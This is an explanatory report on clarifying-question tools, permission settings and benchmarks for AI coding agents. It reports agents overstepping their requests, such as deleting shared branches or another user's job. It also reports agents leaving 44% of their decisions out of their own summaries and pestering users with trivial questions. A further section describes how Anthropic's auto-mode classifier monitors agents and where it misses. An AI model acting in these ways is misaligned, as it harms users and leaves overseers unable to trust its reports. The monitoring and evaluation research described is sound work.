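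That message was false because the user hadn't skipped anything, and a model could reasonably interpret it as permission to choose. Claude Code's optional timer also lets the agent continue, but it sends the model a message that the user may be away, which is usually true and still allows the agent to ask again.

Staff gave a fuller explanation to skizadi_yahoo in *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*. After a question sat idle, the agent could lose its waiting state and carry on without an answer. The fix keeps the connection alive and makes the agent wait again if the connection still drops. These replies are more specific than the documentation and probably closer to what the editor does now.

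The picker doesn't work with every model in Cursor. In March 2026, staff acknowledged in *The Composer model cannot use the AskQuestion tool* that Cursor's own Composer model couldn't use it properly outside Plan mode, though the documentation listed it. The company later withheld the picker from Grok 4.5 in every mode. Users who let Cursor choose the model can lose the picker without knowing why, because the automatic setting may select Grok, as staff explained in *AskQuestion is unavailable in auto mode*. Grok then writes its questions as ordinary text in the chat.

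| Tool | Outside plan mode | If nobody answers | When the agent decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskUserQuestion in Claude Code | Yes, except in subagents | Waits by default | After an optional timer runs out |
| `ask_user` in Copilot CLI | Yes | Stops at the question in ordinary sessions | With `--no-ask-user` |
| askQuestions in VS Code | Yes | Waits, even with permission prompts off | In Autopilot |
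| Question picker in Cursor | Yes, with most models | Should wait in recent builds | After a skipped question |

### Who decides whether to ask

Once the model has called a question tool, ordinary software handles the rest. The harness should display the question, hold the agent and return the answer every time. Failures are bugs. Some bugs in Cursor caused questions to expire, and a user reported another in *Cursor Agent keeps skipping questions in plan mode* (2026), where the agent's questions never appeared on screen. Cursor can fix such bugs in its code. Skizadi_yahoo had tried a rule telling the agent to wait, but staff explained that no rule could reliably prevent the problem.

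The harness can't guarantee that the model asks. In *Wish Cursor would ask more questions back*, ForumDragon described asking Composer to narrow down the source of a bug. After several minutes, it offered four solutions, three of which were impossible for reasons it could have learned by asking. ForumDragon had already tried rules and guides without success. A Cursor employee replied that whether the agent asks or runs with an assumption is "mostly model behavior rather than a definitive guardrail".

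The employee suggested Plan mode, a different model, or a project rule telling the agent to ask about anything it couldn't verify from the code. A project rule is a standing instruction that Cursor adds to the model's context, and the employee called it a helpful nudge but not reliable every time. They later added that Composer often ignores such rules, and that an instruction in the request itself tends to work much better. Where the agent runs also matters, because Cursor designs its cloud agents to need as little user input as possible.

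Other users had the opposite problem. Dan_B, in *Total non-starter*, complained that Cursor had begun to ask structured questions in every new chat, many as trivial as whether it should do what he had just requested. Staff recognised this as a known fault in the model's behaviour. Cursor had no setting to turn the questions off, so staff suggested another rule, which told the agent never to use the question tool. They expected the rule to cut the number of questions a lot but couldn't promise to stop them all, since the model would still have the tool.

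Withholding the tool is more reliable, and Cursor did this with Grok 4.5. In the thread *Grok 4.5 cannot use AskQuestion tool* (Chris_Bellairs, 2026), a staff member eventually explained that the model had often overused the tool during training. But users also lost the convenient format for useful questions, and several said they couldn't plan properly without it. Developers can adjust how often a model asks by training it, instructing it or taking the tool away. Getting it to ask at the right moments is harder, and benchmarks have begun to measure how well models do this.

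### Choosing from the model's own list

Clickable answers are popular because they are convenient. The user who opened *Let agent ask questions in agent mode* preferred clicking a choice to reading a long paragraph of possibilities and typing a reply. Options can also show the user an alternative that a plan may leave out, as when a question offers both offsets and cursors.

The difficulty is that the model that writes the options is the same model that holds the assumption. Here is an invented example. The agent has assumed that every request will now receive a single page, and it asks:

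*How many products should a page hold by default?* 20, 50 or 100.

The developer picks 100 to be safe. All three answers break the partner's nightly copy once the catalogue has more than 100 products, because each assumes that a client that doesn't specify a page size should get one page. The developer could type "old clients must still get everything" under "Other", but the question draws their attention to the number. Because they took part in the decision, they may also be less likely to question it later.

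A better question would ask what should happen to clients that send no parameters. The model could not have written that question because it had not identified this behavior as undecided.

Recommended answers also steer users towards the model's choice. A user who always accepts the highlighted option gets roughly the code that the agent would have written without asking, but waits longer for it. Recommendations can still help, since the model may have read files that the user hasn't, but a click on the recommended option is weak evidence that the user weighed the alternatives.

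A harness can enforce the format of a multiple-choice question without ensuring that the user gets a real choice. One user in Dan_B's thread was asked whether to continue finishing a verification, and the options were "continue finishing", "continue finishing" and "other". Another typed "analyze first" under "Other", and the agent responded by showing the questions again. These two anecdotes can't show how common the problem is.

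### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule helps to explain why users complain about both too many questions and too few. An agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the cost of redoing the work, is greater than the cost of answering:

*chance of a wrong guess × cost of rework > cost of answering*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that old clients need the full list, and that correcting the code afterwards would take 60 minutes. Guessing would then add an average of 12 minutes of correction (20% of 60). If the user can read and answer the question in two minutes, the agent should ask.

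Now suppose the agent has to name the page-size parameter and has found a clear convention elsewhere in the project. If there is a 2% chance that the user wants a different name, and changing it would take 30 minutes, guessing wastes an average of 0.6 minutes. A question that takes two minutes would therefore waste the user's time.

The rule is hard for an agent to apply because the agent has to estimate the chance of being wrong. If it puts the chance that old clients need the full list at 1% when the true figure is 20%, the expected time lost falls to 0.6 minutes in its calculation and it goes ahead. Devin's confidence ratings have the same weakness.

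The calculation also assumes that the answer will correct a wrong guess. In the invented example, the question about page size would save no rework, because every option leads to the same fault, and the user would still lose two minutes. The delay also varies. It may be shorter for someone at the keyboard, especially if the agent groups several questions into one interruption, but if the user is at lunch, the agent may stand idle for an hour. This is a fair argument for cloud agents that seldom ask. But a wrong guess can do more harm than the rework alone, since a partner may have used incomplete stock data for days before anyone finds the fault.

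The agent can also state its assumption and proceed. This is the rule Cursor staff gave Dan_B: "Make reasonable assumptions, state them briefly, and proceed." The user can read one line in a few seconds, so for the parameter name, stating the assumption works much better than asking a question.

In the case of the old clients, it is a poorer substitute. If the agent writes the code first and then reports that existing requests will receive only one page, a developer who objects still faces the 60 minutes of rework. The developer does learn about the problem before the partner does, which may matter a great deal, but only if they read that line. If the same statement appeared in a plan, correcting it would take far less time.

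## Permission prompts and the automatic reviewers replacing them

After a developer approves a plan to paginate the product list, the agent still has to edit `products.py`, run the tests and perhaps install a library. The permission settings determine whether it stops for approval before each step. Until August 2026, Claude Code stopped before most of these steps by default. Now a second model usually reviews the agent's actions instead, and OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex.

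### What triggers a prompt and how long the answer lasts

Claude Code users can set three kinds of rules: a deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. If no rule matches, the permission mode decides. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, Claude Code prompts before most file edits, shell commands and network requests, but reads project files and runs read-only commands without asking.

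Other products prompt at different points. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production agent systems for a position paper, as of April 2026, and found permission prompts, which they call runtime approval, in 15 of them. Some systems prompt for every command, and others only for commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. Still others run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach, and prompt only when the agent needs to go outside those limits. Wang and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

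The survey relies on public documentation. One researcher classified most of the material, and a second spot-checked it. The survey is therefore better evidence of which features companies offer than of how well those features work.

A user who says yes to a prompt can usually choose how long the answer lasts:

- **Once:** the agent may perform this action now, and the same command will prompt again next time.
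- **For the session:** the agent may repeat the action until the session ends.
- **By a standing allow rule:** the harness saves the permission in the user's settings and applies it until someone removes it.

According to Wang and colleagues, the most common design in production is a yes-or-no prompt with an option to remember the answer. Each remembered yes expands what the agent can do without asking, and few mechanisms remove permissions later. In their main text, they name only two systems that let anyone narrow permissions, OpenClaw and Cursor (through its administrator policy), but their appendix adds Claude Code, whose users can edit the settings file. They also observe that few products show users how much the agent's permissions have grown during a session.

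Most permission prompts in production show little more than the raw command on one line. For a file edit, the user may see the changed lines, but for `python check_pages.py` they see only the script's name. That may be enough if they wrote the script themselves, but if the agent just wrote it, they have to open the file or assume the name describes what it does.

### Why `Bash(python:*)` allows almost anything

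Claude Code runs shell commands through a tool named Bash, and an allow rule for it contains a pattern in brackets. `Bash(npm test)` allows one command, which runs a project's tests. `Bash(python:*)` allows every command that begins with `python`. This second rule looks narrow because it names a single program, and a developer could easily add it after approving `python check_pages.py` for the tenth time.

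Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. The script `check_pages.py` might only count the products on each page, but another script could delete a folder, send a file to a website or start any other program on the computer. The rule allows all of these scripts because each command starts with the same word, so the developer has approved every future Python program after seeing one.

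The same goes for `Bash(node:*)`, since Node runs JavaScript. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command, and reports that nearly half of active command-line users had created at least one Bash allow rule by June 2026.

### Permission levels in four products

The table shows what each setting lets the agent do alone. The Claude Code rows describe the product in November 2026. The Cursor and Devin rows are based on Wang and colleagues' survey from April, and the Copilot rows combine that survey with descriptions from Microsoft and GitHub. A pull request (last row) is a proposal to merge finished changes into a project's shared code.

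| Product and level | What runs without a prompt | What still stops for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | Most edits, shell commands and network requests |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Also edits and common file commands inside the project | Most other shell commands |
| Claude Code, plan | Research and writing the plan | The plan |
| Claude Code, auto | Edits inside the project, and other actions that the classifier allows | Actions under an ask rule, and repeated blocks |
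| Claude Code, don't ask | Reading project files and actions the user approved in advance | Nothing, because the harness denies everything else |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Actions under an ask rule, and a few dangerous deletions |
| Copilot CLI, ordinary session | Tools and folders the user has allowed | Other commands |
| Copilot CLI, `--allow-all` | All tool calls | Clarifying questions |
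| Copilot in VS Code, Bypass Approvals (since renamed) | All tool calls | Questions that require a decision |
| Cursor, default | File edits | Shell commands |
| Cursor, Auto-Run | File edits and shell commands | No individual actions |
| Devin | Work inside its cloud sandbox | The plan, then the pull request |

Claude Code's "don't ask" mode is one of its strictest, although the name sounds permissive. Anthropic intends it for unattended automated runs, so the harness refuses any action that would have needed a prompt. It also refuses AskUserQuestion, the tool for clarifying questions, even if the user has written a rule allowing it. For example, an agent that can't tell whether old clients need the full product list has to choose for itself or leave the work undone.

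Cursor gives administrators finer control than the table shows. Depending on the action, their policy can allow it, warn about it, require a further check or deny it.

Devin's approach differs most from the rest. Devin works on a machine in the cloud, so a bad command there can't delete files from the developer's laptop, and the user approves a plan and a pull request instead of each command. The pull request shows every changed line, including the default of 50 products per page and the code that decides what old clients receive. Someone reviewing a finished change is also more likely to think about what it does than someone deciding whether to allow a single edit. But by then the agent has done all the work, and the change may be long. Devin can also start coding thirty seconds after it shows a plan, so the pull request may be the first thing anyone reads.

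### How auto mode judges an action

Anthropic calls the reviewing model in auto mode the classifier. Claude Code handles a tool call in this order:

1. The harness applies the user's rules, and a matching rule normally decides the matter. It sets aside broad allow rules such as `Bash(python:*)` while auto mode is on, because the classifier would otherwise never see the commands they cover.
2. It allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory. There are exceptions for sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings.
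3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. If the classifier allows the action, it runs. If not, the model receives a reason, usually the name of the rule that the action would have broken.

The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the two stages together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.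 These figures describe an early version, and Anthropic has since changed both the model and the rules.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one could win approval for a bad action. It also withholds the results of tool calls, since a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. But without this information, if the agent tries to cancel a job named "abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

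The classifier also has to determine what the user has authorised. Anthropic deliberately made it conservative, so anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. The classifier is supposed to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

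In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat an instruction to clean up a pull request as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The automatic reviewer thus has the same difficulty with underspecified requests as the agent it reviews.

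If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying" in the conversation, the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction. To permit a blocked action, the user must name the specific danger, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a block must be guaranteed.

Subagents need extra checks because they receive their instructions from the main agent. Those instructions, including any details the main agent invented, would look like the user's own request to a reviewer watching only the subagent. The classifier therefore checks the task before a subagent starts, while the main agent's additions are still recognisable, and reviews the subagent's work at the end.

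When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the job or ask the user for permission. The user also gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to just one more attempt, which matters in a session with hundreds of actions.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to permission prompts. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Users can't change these limits. Repeated blocks can mean that the agent is attempting something the user wouldn't want, but Anthropic says they usually mean that the classifier knows too little about the systems at the user's company. Without a user interface, Claude Code has nobody to prompt. Anthropic's engineers originally wrote that the run would then end, but according to the current documentation,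 Claude Code refuses the action and the agent carries on.

### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic offered it first to Team plan customers and recommended using it in isolated environments. Pro plan customers got access in May, according to *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026). In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) made it an option for customers using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

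On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had chosen their own default kept it. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

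Enterprise and API customers at first had to opt in, as the August announcement still says, but Anthropic's changelog shows that this requirement ended on 28 September. Since then, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan and provider unless someone has configured another mode. Administrators can change the default or turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health records, start in Manual mode.

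For API users, the default also depends on how they run the agent. A developer who pays through an API account and opens Claude Code in a terminal gets auto mode. A company that builds its own application with the Agent SDK gets Manual mode unless it chooses another. If the application has no way to grant approval, the harness denies any action that needs it.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. The announcement probably concerns Anthropic's other apps, since Claude Code had already switched in September.

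### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's reviewer has less to review because Codex relies more on its sandbox. As OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, the main agent works in a sandbox that lets it read files and, depending on the settings, write to the project. When the agent needs to do something outside those limits, it requests approval, and a separate agent reviews the request in the user's place. The sandbox itself doesn't change. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. That approval rate doesn't show how careful the reviewer is, because it depends on how many of the requests were dangerous. The reviewer gives a reason when it rejects a request, and OpenAI found in internal use that Codex then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. Repeated rejections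 end the run, partly to discourage the agent from trying to game the reviewer.

### Harmless edits that build the wrong feature

Wang and colleagues argued in April that people were indispensable to these decisions. Part of their evidence was that none of the 21 systems used intent anchoring, their term for software checking the agent's actions against the user's request without further input from the user. Auto mode fits that description fairly well and was already in preview, so their count was arguably out of date when they made it. Now that auto mode is Claude Code's default, industry practice supports their position much less. Their point that no model can supply a requirement the user never stated is stronger, and it applies to a reviewer as much as to the agent.

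An automatic reviewer can still catch some hidden assumptions. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searches the computing cluster, assumes that the job with the most similar name is the right one and tries to delete it. The classifier should block the deletion because the job may belong to someone else. It only has to detect that the agent picked the target itself and that a wrong choice would do damage, not work out which job the user meant.

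The pagination task gives the classifier much less evidence to judge. Suppose the agent assumes that old clients should receive only the first 50 products and edits `products.py` accordingly. The edit is inside the project, so it never reaches the classifier. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can review them through version control, which records every change, but someone still has to do that review.

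Sending the edit to the classifier probably wouldn't help. The edit adds the pagination the user asked for, deletes nothing, sends no data anywhere and is easy to undo. Neither the agent nor the classifier has information about the partner's stock system, so nothing would lead the classifier to block the edit. The command to run the tests afterwards does go to the classifier, but it is harmless too.

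Auto mode also removes the edit prompt shown in Manual mode, though that prompt was never a good place to notice a product decision. Developers may be better off if they spend the time they save reading the plan or the finished change, but if they read neither, nobody reviews the decision.

The next steps might not expose the mistake either. By default, auto mode lets the agent push changes to any ordinary branch of the project's repository, including the shared main branch. Anthropic originally blocked direct pushes to the main branch but has since loosened this rule. Auto mode blocks deployments to production by default. But if the developer sees that the tests have passed and tells the agent to deploy the pagination change, the classifier would correctly treat the deployment as authorised, and the mistake would go live.

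## Benchmark tests: do agents ask about what is missing?

The fault in the pagination change would surface much earlier if the agent asked, before writing the code, what old clients should receive. It is hard to measure whether agents ask such questions in ordinary work, because nobody keeps a list of the questions they should have asked. Benchmark designers get such a list by deliberately removing information from the tasks.

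### How a clarification benchmark works

Benchmark designers start with a task that has a complete description and a set of tests for the finished code. They remove some details from the description and give the agent the rest. The agent can question a simulated user, usually a language model that answers from the full description. The agent then writes the code, and the designers score its questions, its code or both.

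For the product list, the full description might specify offset pagination, a default page size of 50 products, and that clients sending no parameters still get the whole list. The agent would see only "add pagination to the product-list API" and get credit for each of these three decisions it asked about.

Early work relied partly on human participants. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) used ten for its first evaluation, then switched to simulated answers because using people made the tests expensive and hard to reproduce. Most later benchmarks use simulated users from the start.

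Researchers usually report three figures for the questions. Suppose the designers removed four decisions and the agent asks five questions, two of which each uncover a missing decision:

- **Recall** is the share of missing decisions that the agent asked about. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.
- **Precision** is the share of the agent's questions that were useful. Here it is 2 out of 5, or 0.4.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 0.44.

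F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so an agent can't score well by asking one safe question or by asking fifty to cover everything. Some benchmarks also include tasks with nothing missing and measure how often the agent asks a question anyway, called the false-positive rate. Others count how many exchanges the agent needs.

Tests of the finished code show whether the questions helped. But they give an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement the same score as one that asked, as *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, points out.

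### What missing information costs

Three benchmarks compare code written with and without the missing details. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) uses shortened versions of real issue reports from open-source Python projects. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) makes short programming exercises vague. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks built from paid jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The table gives the share of tasks in which the code passed all its tests.

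| Benchmark and model writing the code | Details missing | After questions | Full details |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asking What Matters*, Seed OSS 36B | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% |
| *ClarEval*, GPT-4o | 8.9% | Not tested here | 89.0% |
| *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.0% | 49.0% | 75.0% |
| *SWE-Clar*, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.0% | 39.0% | 71.0% |

When agents could ask questions, they recovered about half to three quarters of the performance they had lost to missing details. This is a large benefit, but the set-ups more or less guaranteed some questions, because the designers either told the agent to clarify the requirements or gave that job to a separate, dedicated model. The results are therefore better evidence of how much questions help than of whether a coding agent would ask on its own.

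### Which details are worth asking about

Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied which kinds of missing information most reduce an agent's performance. They read experts' comments on 112 badly underspecified issues and sorted the gaps into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, reproduction steps, and software versions. They then used GPT-5 to rewrite 500 issues three times each, leaving out different categories, and ran an agent on 700 of the rewritten issues. The agent solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

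They divided that loss among the categories using Shapley values, a game theory method for splitting credit when several things contribute to one result. Suppose, for example, that an agent fixes 20% of bugs when the report contains neither the error message nor the Python version, 40% with only the error message, 24% with only the version, and 50% with both.

The error message adds 20 points if it comes first (40 − 20) and 26 if it comes after the version (50 − 24), so its Shapley value is the average, 23. The version adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, for an average of 7. The two values add up to the full 30-point rise from 20% to 50%. Averaging over both orders splits the items' joint effect between them.

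Six categories produce many more combinations, so the researchers trained a model to predict success from which categories were present and calculated the values from its predictions. Error information had the largest average effect, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour scored 0.057. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend.

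The paper also argues that the details people omit most often aren't the ones agents most need, but its figures are inconsistent. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the underspecified issues and error information from 33%, while a table reverses the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the detail people omit most often and the one agents most need, which largely undermines the argument.

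The ranking probably doesn't apply to a request like the pagination one either. Most of the issues resemble bug reports, where an error message can lead the agent straight to the faulty file. A new feature has no error message, and the agent doesn't know the expected behaviour, such as what an old client should receive.

Their second finding, about which questions a user can answer, is easier to apply elsewhere. They counted a question as answerable if the information it asked for was in the full issue but not the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as "Which Python version?", while unanswerable ones asked for judgements or internal details, such as "What is the optimal version?" Asking more questions didn't reliably help, since success levelled off while the share of answerable questions fell.

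The researchers used both findings to train CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters that only writes clarifying questions. They rewarded it for questions that were specific, answerable by a user, not already answered in the issue, and in the more valuable categories. On 250 test issues, the coding agent solved 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's. The two are about equal, since the difference is only three issues, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

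The reward for answerable questions mattered most. Without it, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. Even the full version of CLARITI scored only 0.37 on answerability, so the simulated user couldn't answer most of its questions. In one case, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer.

### Three ways to make a request vague

*ClarEval* tests whether the kind of vagueness matters. Its designers took 750 short programming problems and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in three ways, giving 2,250 tasks. Applied to the product list, the rewrites might look like this:

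- **Missing goal:** the request describes the product list and its clients but doesn't say to paginate it.
- **Missing premise:** it asks for pagination but leaves out that old clients must keep the full list.
- **Ambiguous term:** it asks the agent to "make the product list more manageable".

GPT-4o did worst on tasks with ambiguous terms. Without clarification, it solved 6.7% of them, compared with 9.8% of tasks with a missing goal and 10.4% of tasks with a missing premise. The differences are small, since these percentages would match 11, 16 and 17 solved problems out of 164. A plausible reason for them is that a term like "manageable" looks like a complete instruction, so the problem is harder to notice than a missing input format.

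The designers then let eleven agents question a simulated user that followed a fixed script. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical details and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%. OpenAI's Codex and Aider, an open-source coding tool, both ran on GPT-5, but Codex recovered 75% and Aider 40%. The software around a model may therefore affect how well it clarifies a request, though the paper doesn't isolate the cause.

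The agents also grouped their questions differently. GPT5-Coder tended to ask several in one message and needed 1.5 exchanges on average to settle a detail. Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4, because it often asked about one thing, waited, and only then identified something else it needed. This is evidence in favour of tools that can show several questions at once, such as AskUserQuestion.

*ClarEval*'s rankings are less useful than its categories. All the agents were instructed to seek clarification, so their high scores don't show that they would ask without that instruction. Some of the leads reported in the text are also much larger than those in the results table. For example, the text puts GPT5-Coder about 20 percentage points ahead of the next models at spotting missing premises in its first message, but the table shows a lead of three points.

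### Asking before coding or during it

The *SWE-Clar* tasks are closer to commercial work. Each of the 100 tasks comes from an Upwork job that paid at least $4,000, and the agent has to build new software for a client who left out important requirements. A language model plays the client, and another model checks the client's replies for mistakes before the coding agent sees them.

After the conversation, the designers test two copies of the agent. One writes the software without further help, and the other answers questions about what the client wanted. This separates agents that misunderstood the requirements from agents that understood them and still wrote faulty code, and both problems occurred. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, but its software failed at least one acceptance test in 33 of the 100 tasks.

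The agents had instructions to clarify anything critical to delivery and no limit on questions, but they still stopped early. On average, they ended the conversation after the client had fully explained between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. These figures exclude partly explained requirements, and agents could learn some of the rest from the project files. Even so, the results are good evidence that telling an agent to ask doesn't make it ask enough.

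Li and Wang's team also tested when agents should ask questions, using GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash. Both models did much better when they finished their questions before they started coding than when they could switch between the two throughout. Allowing them to switch lowered Luna's success rate from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%, even though some problems only come up once there is code.

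Both models also answered fewer questions about the requirements correctly when they could keep asking the client questions. The researchers suggest that an agent may confuse its earlier assumptions with the client's later corrections. For example, if the agent has already built offset pagination when the client asks for cursors, its conversation history contains both designs and a lot of code for the wrong one.

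This favours asking questions in a planning stage at the start, at least for these two models, which were among the weaker ones in the test. It also makes Cursor's attempt to let the agent keep working while a question is open look risky. But it doesn't justify a ban on later questions. *HiL-Bench* contains gaps that an agent can discover only as it explores the project. When leading models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, none recovered more than a fraction of its full-information performance. An agent can't ask about products with identical creation dates, for example, until it has found them.

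### Claude Code on ClarifyCodeBench

*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) consists of underspecified programming problems, each with a list of the questions an agent should ask. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a new way of choosing questions with two harnesses, Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands.

CONTRA first has a model write many possible questions. It discards those that have nothing to do with the program's behaviour or that the request already answers, and tests the rest by running code:

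1. The model writes two plausible answers to the question.
2. It generates three programs for each answer.
3. CONTRA runs all six programs on the same inputs, at least seven of them.
4. It treats an output as reliable if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it.
5. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different reliable outputs on at least one input.

For example, CONTRA keeps the question of whether a page should hold 20 or 50 products by default, because the programs return lists of different lengths for a catalogue of 60 products. It drops the question of whether to name an internal variable `page` or `chunk`, since all six programs should return the same list. This test is close to Wu's definition of an implicit assumption, except that software does the checking.

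The comparison used 419 underspecified tasks and 80 complete ones, with at most five questions per task. All three systems ran on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Complete tasks with a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20.9% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| OpenHands | 14.3% | 8.4% | 10.6% | 32.5% |
| CONTRA | 19.1% | 20.7% | 19.9% | 5.0% |

Claude Code asked about roughly one in sixteen of the missing details. It asked needless questions on only 4 of the 80 complete tasks, so its main fault was asking too little. OpenHands found slightly more of the missing details but asked needless questions on 26 complete tasks. CONTRA found more than three times as many missing details as Claude Code and asked needless questions on just as few complete tasks, though it still missed about 80% of the details.

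These are the most direct figures on a commercial product, but they don't describe what most Claude Code customers get, because Qwen3.8-27B is not a Claude model. Recall depends heavily on the model. When Fang and colleagues simply instructed other models to ask a question or write code, it ranged from 14% for GPT-5-mini to 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published set-up also doesn't mention plan mode, which would have given the agent further instructions to ask. Some of the researchers helped create the benchmark, so CONTRA's lead needs confirmation on other tests. Measuring how often Claude Code asks in real projects would require usage logs.

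Better questions also improved the code only slightly. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA raised recall from 15% to 37%, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gain was 1.2 percentage points. The models may often guess correctly on familiar programming problems, the tests may not cover the details that the questions settled, or the models may fail to use the good answers they receive.

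### What Claude Code leaves out of its reports

Fang and colleagues also ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 on 40 small changes to six Python projects. For each change, the agent edited one function and briefly explained what it had done. A plugin based on CONTRA then searched for decisions the user might want to know about. Its report covered choices the request left open, changes beyond the request, and work the agent had put off.

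The plugin's search found 262 decisions, and 116 of them (44%) were missing from the agent's own report. A separate comparison covered only decisions that the agent did report. Without the plugin, the agent explained what the request had left open, what it chose and what it could have done instead for only 2 of 70 decisions. With the plugin, it did so for 31 of 67.

One example began with the request "Add Brotli decoding support". The agent reported that support for Brotli, a compression format, was included when available. But it worked only with version 1.25 or later of the urllib3 library, and the project still accepted version 1.21.1. Users with an older version would silently get the older formats. It was unclear from the request whether that was acceptable, and the agent didn't report that anyone needed to decide.

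The 44% figure is probably not a reliable rate of hidden assumptions, because another run of Claude Opus 5 did the independent search, no developer judged which of the 262 decisions mattered, and the agent was told to keep its explanation brief. But the result suggests that the rule Cursor staff gave users, to make reasonable assumptions and state them briefly, can fail because the agent doesn't state its assumptions clearly. It can accurately describe what it did without saying that it chose between options.

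### When agents notice that they are stuck

Agents do better when the lack of information causes a visible failure and they have a way to ask for help. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repair tasks with added obstacles that only outside help could remove. In 19,371 runs with eight models, nearly every agent that needed help gathered enough evidence to know it, but a third kept trying until they used up their budget.

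Giving the agents a tool to ask for help cut that share from 34.0% to 6.7%. This is a good argument for the question tools in commercial products, and against switching them off during long unattended runs. But repeated failures warn a blocked agent that something is wrong, while an agent that gives old clients only the first 50 products gets no such warning because its tests pass.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, distinguishes agents that don't notice missing information from agents that notice and invent it. An ask-the-user tool might help with the second problem, because the agent has already noticed the gap, but it can do little about the first. Training may help with both. In *HiL-Bench*, a model with 32 billion parameters that was trained to ask better questions also solved more tasks, including in a field it hadn't trained on.

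### The benefit of a plan that nobody reads

Getting better code from plan mode doesn't necessarily mean that the user's review of the plan made the difference. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows why by testing a planning step with no human in it.

PAUSE lets a coding agent investigate a problem until it first tries to edit the source code. In the recorded runs, this happened after a median of 60% of the agent's actions. PAUSE blocks that edit and sends the task and the investigation so far to a second model, which writes one repair plan. The agent receives the plan and continues.

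The small open model Qwen3-Coder solved 65.0% of 500 Python repair tasks when the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the plan, up from 50.2%. In another harness, the share rose from 45.4% to 62.2%. Both gains came without a person reading or approving anything.

A further experiment shows where the gains came from. The researchers took 223 failed runs and restarted each from a point shortly before the first edit:

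| What the agent received | Failed tasks it then solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 9 (4.0%) |
| A prompt to reconsider its reasoning | 13 (5.8%) |
| A plan written by its own model | 12 (5.4%) |
| A plan written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 (35.4%) |

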